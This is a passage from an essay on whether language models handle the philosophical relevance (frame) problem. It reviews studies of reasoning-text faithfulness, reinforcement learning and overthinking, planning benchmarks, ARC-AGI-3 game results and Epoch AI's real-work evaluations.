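Most of these results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the leading companies' training may work differently. Even if the pattern holds for larger models, training still brings a real gain by Dennett's standard, under which a creature that needs a million years to solve a problem is not intelligent. A model that needs 256 tries to produce a right answer is searching, and it depends on an outside checker to pick that answer out. A trained model that succeeds in one try avoids most of that search because it is more likely to take a right approach from the start. But this improvement can come from recalling what earned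 a reward on similar problems just as easily as from recognising what matters in a new one.

### What the written reasoning can prove

Much of the evidence about strategy, including Gemini's tendency to clear the table, comes from reading what a model wrote. It is only useful if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models learned from the path alone. Others first learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, which let a program check every step.

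In a third group, the researchers paired each maze with the search steps from a different maze, so the steps had the right form but had nothing to do with the problem.

| Training and test mazes | Path only | Correct search steps | Steps from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Cave-like, with loops | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |

Writing something first clearly helped, but the text didn't have to be about the maze. The researchers suggest that a consistent form mattered more than correct content. The extra tokens may also have let the models do calculations that the words didn't describe.

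Reinforcement learning made the reasoning text less reliable in one case. The cave-maze model trained on correct steps improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This complicates a theorem by Wen and colleagues, which shows that rewarding right answers also strengthens right reasoning. The theorem assumes that sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to produce a right answer. When unsound reasoning is just as likely to produce one, the reward does not discourage it.

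*Beyond Semantics* also casts doubt on token counts as a measure of effort. The loop-free model wrote more for harder mazes when they were like those in its training (rank correlation 0.98), but on cave-like mazes, length and difficulty were almost unrelated (0.02). So a model may write more because a task is unfamiliar rather than because it needs more work. That could explain part of Gemini's extra writing on the disguised planning tasks.

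These models show that useful reasoning text can be misleading about how a model works. But they had fewer than 400 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, so they can't show that the reasoning text of o1 or Gemini is meaningless. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 ordinary open reasoning models by planting a plausible but flawed argument at the start of their reasoning. A model counted as faithful if it followed the argument to the wrong answer, or if it pointed out the flaw and changed course. It failed if it changed its position without explanation, or if the planted argument had no effect on its reasoning or answer.

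The models failed in 49.7% of cases. They passed 24% of the time on programming, 28% on mathematics and 70% on legal questions. Reinforcement learning on top of earlier fine-tuning lowered the pass rate in two model families, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other.

Most failures happened after the researchers had planted an error, and the models contradicted themselves much less often when no error was planted, so the results don't show that half of all reasoning text is false. Some failures were also useful behaviour. A model that ignores a bad argument without saying so and gets the sum right fails the test, although most users would be glad of the result. The planted argument usually did affect what followed, so the reasoning text played some part in producing the output.

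For the planning results, this means that a statement in the reasoning text is better evidence than the absence of one. When Gemini named a disguised puzzle, it had almost certainly recognised it, but it may also have used its knowledge of puzzles it didn't name.

### Knowing when to stop

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. This is a practical version of what Fodor called Hamlet's problem. One might expect reinforcement learning to fix it, since a model that never finishes gets no reward.

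In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the versions they started from, which already wrote long chains of thought. A model's score under a token limit is the share of answers it finishes multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right. If a model finishes 60% of its answers and half of those are right, it scores 30%. If training raises the share finished to 90% and half of those are still right, the score rises to 45%, although the model is no better at solving the problems.

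At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Yang picked out the problems on which training had helped most at the lower limit. The trained models scored 68% on these and the originals scored 44%, but the originals reached 80% when allowed about 64,000 tokens. The originals could already solve many of these problems but had run out of tokens.

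In a separate experiment, Yang trained a model on physics problems and found that it used words like "wait" and "actually" half as often afterwards. It was no less accurate on the problems it finished both before and after training. Training had apparently removed many useless second thoughts.

But training didn't always make models briefer. Models trained under generous limits often learned to write more, and some finished less often. They seem to have learned whatever length earned the most reward under their training limit, which is a cruder skill than judging whether further thought is worthwhile on a particular problem. Where the original models already had enough room, the gain came mainly from being right more often. Very little of it came from problems that the original had failed in all eight tries.

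Questions with missing premises show especially clearly why a solver needs a stopping rule. Suppose Jessica is six years older than Claire, and the question is how old Jessica is. Nobody can answer without Claire's age. A solver that can identify the relevant facts should notice immediately that this one is missing, while one that searches for a number could continue indefinitely or make one up.

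The impossible planning goals pose a similar problem, since the right response is also to stop and say that no solution exists. When random strings replaced the names, o1-preview produced a full plan for 79% of the impossible tasks. Some of the maze models instead kept writing up to their limit of 32,000 tokens without finding a valid path. The models in Apple's puzzle study stopped early on hard puzzles, which used fewer tokens but didn't produce correct answers. The length of a model's answer therefore doesn't show whether it stopped too late or too soon.

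It would be unfair to fault a model just for reasoning at length, because people search and make notes too. A chess player works through possible replies and someone moving house writes lists, and neither habit suggests that they lack a sense of what matters. Notes also let people handle problems that would overload their memory, much as written steps help a transformer track a changing state. But unlike Dennett's list-making robot, a sensible person leaves most things off the list, such as the fact that packing the plates won't change the colour of the walls.

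Physics problems test this kind of selection better than blocks do, because the solver must first decide which principle applies and which effects to neglect, and careful algebra won't correct a wrong choice. Before the reinforcement learning that Yang studied, five of the starting models got 85% to 91% of their finished answers right on a mathematics test, but only 21% to 56% on physics. The physics problems may have been harder in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure selection alone. Yang also trained a model on physics problems it could almost never solve, and tried five ways of supplying the physical setup for each one. This didn't clearly improve on ordinary reinforcement learning when the model faced new problems without that help.

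## Tests in which the relevant facts are not given in advance

Solvers of Yang's physics problems had to choose the principle themselves, but they were still given the quantities needed for the answer. Planning tests provide far more information, because they describe a small world completely. Philosophers have long objected that success in such a world can't show that a machine can handle the relevance problem.

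### The objection from fully described worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an objection about "microworlds", limited settings in which the potentially relevant facts are fixed and known beforehand. Applied to planning tests, the argument goes like this:

1. The relevance problem arises in open-ended situations, where nobody has settled what might matter.
2. A PDDL task lists every object, property and action, and its conventions stipulate that an action has no effects except the listed ones.
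3. A model can therefore solve PDDL tasks without facing the relevance problem, so its success can't show that it has solved that problem.

If anything, this understates how much help the solver gets, because whoever writes a PDDL task also chooses its vocabulary. Fodor showed why that matters by inventing the word "fridgeon". A particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The law of inertia works only when the world is described in suitable terms. A PDDL blocks puzzle supplies the solver with such terms, including "clear" and "on the table".

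The conclusion also seems right, though limited. Fast Downward solves these tasks in a fraction of a second, and nobody thinks it can judge what is relevant.

But if success on planning tests shows nothing about relevance, it is hard to see how failure could have shown anything either. A critic might reply that failing a written driving test shows that someone isn't ready to drive, while passing it doesn't show that they are. That is fair, but it only makes success weaker evidence than failure, and doesn't mean that success is no evidence at all.

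Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model handles relevance well. They expect a model that does to pass the test 90% of the time, and one that doesn't to pass 60% of the time, perhaps by searching.

| Result | Calculation | New estimate that the model handles relevance well |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) | 60% |
| Fail | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) | 20% |

Here failure lowers the estimate by 30 points and success raises it by only 10. The sizes of these shifts depend on the numbers chosen, but as long as both results are possible, one can count as evidence only if the other does too. Anyone who took GPT-4's failure at Mystery Blocksworld as evidence about relevance therefore has to give some weight to Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with random strings.

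Passes and failures on these planning tests probably both deserve little weight. A search program can pass without any sense of relevance, and a person with a good sense of relevance might easily lose track of a 40-step plan written in random strings.

One reply to the objection is that the model must still apply the stipulation about unlisted effects, which GPT-4o sometimes failed to do. This is a good reply for the technical frame problem but a weak one for the relevance problem, because applying the stipulation is easier than discovering which effects to list.

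Another reply is that human judgement of relevance is also bounded and fallible. The encyclopedia gives the example of a novice chess player who can see the whole board but overlooks what a move will lead to. Novices still have a sense of relevance, so failure in a fully described world like chess can't show that a thinker lacks one. Fodor answers that human limits don't explain when to stop thinking, but his answer concerns how relevance works rather than who has a sense of it.

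Neither reply makes a planning task open-ended. That takes a different kind of test.

### Ten facts about a city

Oka tried to test the philosophers' problem directly. The prompt gives the model the role of a city guide and lists ten facts, including an old café, train delays, free ice cream at a shopping mall and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The model has to identify which of them affect the route to the library. It is then told that the path near the café has closed and that the user wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

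The follow-up is the best part of the design because it changes which facts are relevant. Train delays that didn't matter to someone walking to the library now matter to someone catching a train. But the model still only has to sort ten facts that someone has picked out for it. The prompt also contains no map, so nobody can tell whether the unsafe building is on the way, and there is no correct route to compare an answer with.

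Each of the 13 models answered five times. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, graded the answers from 0 to 10 on six criteria, only one of which was about selecting relevant information. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test. These are the averages for the four commercial models:

| Model | Total, out of 60 | Selecting relevant information, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 53.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 8.2 |
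| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 7.4 |

The other nine were small open models, none of which averaged more than 28.

The reasoning model o3 came first, but it led by one point on a ten-point scale on the relevant criterion, and the grader may have scored it higher for its writing. The grader praised o3's tables and clear explanations. It also ranked o3 first on an unrelated task about an imaginary object called a "kluben", in which the model had to invent a story and describe the object's feelings.

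The scores of two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 give more reason for doubt. The original scored 28 and a compressed version scored 19, although Oka says the content of their answers was superficially identical and suggests that small differences in wording or tone may have affected the grade. That nine-point gap is larger than o3's lead over GPT-4o. Oka acknowledges that the grades need checking against human judges. A version of the test with a map would be better still, because a program could check whether the route avoided the closed path.

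### Games without instructions

A game can be scored without a grader because a program determines who has won. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced 135 small games with no instructions about what the controls do, which shapes matter or what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The prompt tells AI models only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win.

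The games rely on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. They contain no letters, numbers or conventional signs like green for "go". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two finished it the first time they saw it.

Scores depend on how many actions a model needs to complete a level, compared with a typical successful person:

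Score for a level = (the person's actions / the model's actions)<sup>2</sup>

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. A model that takes fewer actions than a person gets a small bonus, and a run ends if the model uses about five times as many. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that completed only the first, in as many actions as a person, would score 6.7%.

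In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on these games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly matched the best conventional planner on tasks that gave it the rules but used random strings for names, yet it made almost no progress on the games, where it had to find the rules itself. This is good evidence for the objection about fully described worlds, although the games also require a model to read a grid and remember what it has tried.

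ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records from two later models that also scored below 1%. AI tools compared the records with a written solution to each game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without seeing why it mattered. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had found the control that turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen the paint, but it never connected the two. It could describe the effects of its actions, which is most of what the technical frame problem requires, but it missed their relevance to the goal.

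The models also kept mistaking the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games. Winning one level didn't always help them with the next. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite a mistaken idea of what clicking did, carried the idea into the second level and never recovered.

Scores on the standard test setup then rose fast. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. For November, Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, and his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also became the first model to score 100%, but only with a special setup, as Faisal (2026)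 notes in *ARC Prize 2026*.

### What the model can remember between moves

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes and loses its hidden reasoning after each action. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning and compresses the older parts of a long session.

The difference became a public dispute in August. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had run GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning preserved and claimed a better result than Claude Opus 5, while ARC Prize defended a single setup for every company. ARC Prize has since reported both. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, with average costs per game, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

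| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost per game, standard setup | Cost per game, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

Each run covered 55 games, so the best standard result cost about $26,000 in total and the best adapted one about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

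On the adapted setup, every increase in reasoning effort made the run cheaper, presumably because more reasoning before each move led to fewer moves or less repeated work.

In the bottom row, the model oddly did twice as well on the standard setup with no reasoning effort as with low effort. One possible explanation is that a model with no hidden reasoning writes its working in the visible reply, which carries over to the next move, while hidden reasoning would have been lost. That would also fit the 96.7% in the same row.

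The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* bases the claim in its title on figures like these. A harness is the software around a model. The claim seems too strong, because the adapter contains no information about the games. It can keep a model from forgetting that a key turns the bucket, but the model must still infer that turning the bucket matters.

People also design harnesses for particular games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. In the successful case, the people who wrote the strategy had probably already decided much of what was relevant.

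The adapted setup allows a fairer comparison between models and people, since the human testers kept their memories between moves. The standard setup is harder in a way that bears on relevance, because the model has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter three levels later, and it may permanently lose a detail it leaves out. Poor choices about what to keep may therefore explain some of the gap between the two scores. Some of the gap must also come from having to work things out again, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

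### What the games show about relevance

On the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. So it wasn't solving levels by pressing keys at random. The designers had also rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries.

A model can still use search on ARC-AGI-3, because the benchmark counts only actions in the game. The model can consider thousands of possible moves in its reasoning without lowering its score. But it can't search this way until it has some idea of the rules, and to form that idea it must already have worked out which features of the screen matter.

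One of Astra's notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It reduces 4,096 coloured cells to the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and which way the player faces. Astra found these terms itself, and with them it could describe a move as changing one or two things and leaving the rest alone. The person who writes a PDDL task normally provides such terms. Notes don't always show how a model reached its answer, but this is still better evidence that a model can identify relevant facts than anything in the planning tests.

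Recall remains a possible explanation, however. The foundation believes that material from its two earlier tests was in the training data of leading models. Those puzzles show colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number without being given the key. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones by design, but a developer could still have trained a model on many similar games. Specialised preparation can evidently achieve a lot. According to Faisal, a system from Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and all the winning entries can run offline.

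Progress is also uneven. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Inkling 2 Small, a November model, with 81.7% on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, in which a few worked examples show the rule. It scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Finding a rule in well-chosen examples is apparently much easier than deciding what to try to find one.

The games are also less open-ended than they look. Somebody designed each of them, so most of what appears on the screen is there for a reason, and one of a handful of controls must lead towards winning. A player who assumes this can rule out most of the possibilities that make a kitchen difficult. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Players don't get the list of facts and rules that PDDL provides, but the set of things that could matter is still small.

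### Research tasks at Epoch AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI has tested something close to this prediction by giving models work that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects.

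In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models that had to gather their own context and use tools, and judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. In this round, which Epoch published in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round, which covered six models. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any of the tasks, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

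On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Picking out key findings is very close to the relevance problem. A set of results can support hundreds of true statements, and the writer of a report has to find the few that would change what a reader thinks, without a prompt that lists the candidates or a rule that guarantees a particular result matters.

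Relying on first attempts is a different weakness. A model that got its results by extensive search should try several approaches and compare them. These models apparently stopped too early, the opposite of the overthinking that Gema and colleagues found in the apple and orange example. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so comparing more attempts might not have helped them much.

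Epoch's test is the most realistic of those described here, but the worst at isolating the ability to judge relevance. A weak report can come from poor writing, a misused tool, missing background knowledge or a different idea of what Epoch's readers care about. Epoch also hires people who are good at this work, so most adults would probably fall short of its standard too. The result therefore doesn't show that the models lack an ordinary person's sense of what matters.

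Epoch could make its test more informative by also giving the models a list of the key findings and asking for the same report again. If the reports then met the standard, the obstacle had been choosing the findings, whereas reports that were still poor would mean the failure mostly had another cause. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of check when they gave a model a computed list of reachable facts.

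### Systems that don't store beliefs as sentences

A language model stores what it learned in training across billions of numerical weights. Unlike the tea-making robot, it has no list of beliefs written as sentences, so some philosophers would say that the frame problem never arises for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions about relevance. One is how sentence-like representations could capture relevance when it depends on context. That question applies only to systems built on such representations. The other, which could be asked of any thinker, is how inference can keep to what is relevant without an impractical amount of computation.

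One form of the second question does not arise for a neural network. A given language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whichever fact is relevant, and it never goes through its knowledge item by item.

But fast access to knowledge is only part of the difficulty. As the encyclopedia points out, a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. We still need to explain how a thinker would realise that bananas and mandolins mattered to the task. A language model must rely on associations formed during training. Whether these suit a new situation has to be tested, and the tests with irrelevant information added show that they sometimes don't.

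Several philosophers have argued that the problem does arise for neural networks. Dreyfus blamed it on sentence-like representations, but he didn't think that doing without them was always enough to solve it. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings. Dreyfus objected that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded only to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant.

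Something like this applies to a model that does arithmetic with any number it sees in a school math problem. It applies less well to GPT-6 Astra, which usually worked out what a shape or key meant in each game, even though the same one can mean different things in different games.

Reasoning models also write things down, which complicates the matter. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated by Astra's notes. Those notes are a set of sentence-like beliefs, and they bring back the original frame problem on a small scale. If a note records that the player is empty-handed and the player then picks something up, the note is wrong until the model changes it, and other notes may depend on it.

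In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program called sync_state.py to check its predictions against what it observed. This check is a practical answer to Fodor's worry that a robot can't know whether it has revised everything that needed revising. It works in the maze because the game shows the result of every move, whereas the robot with the teacup would have to think of looking for the spoon.
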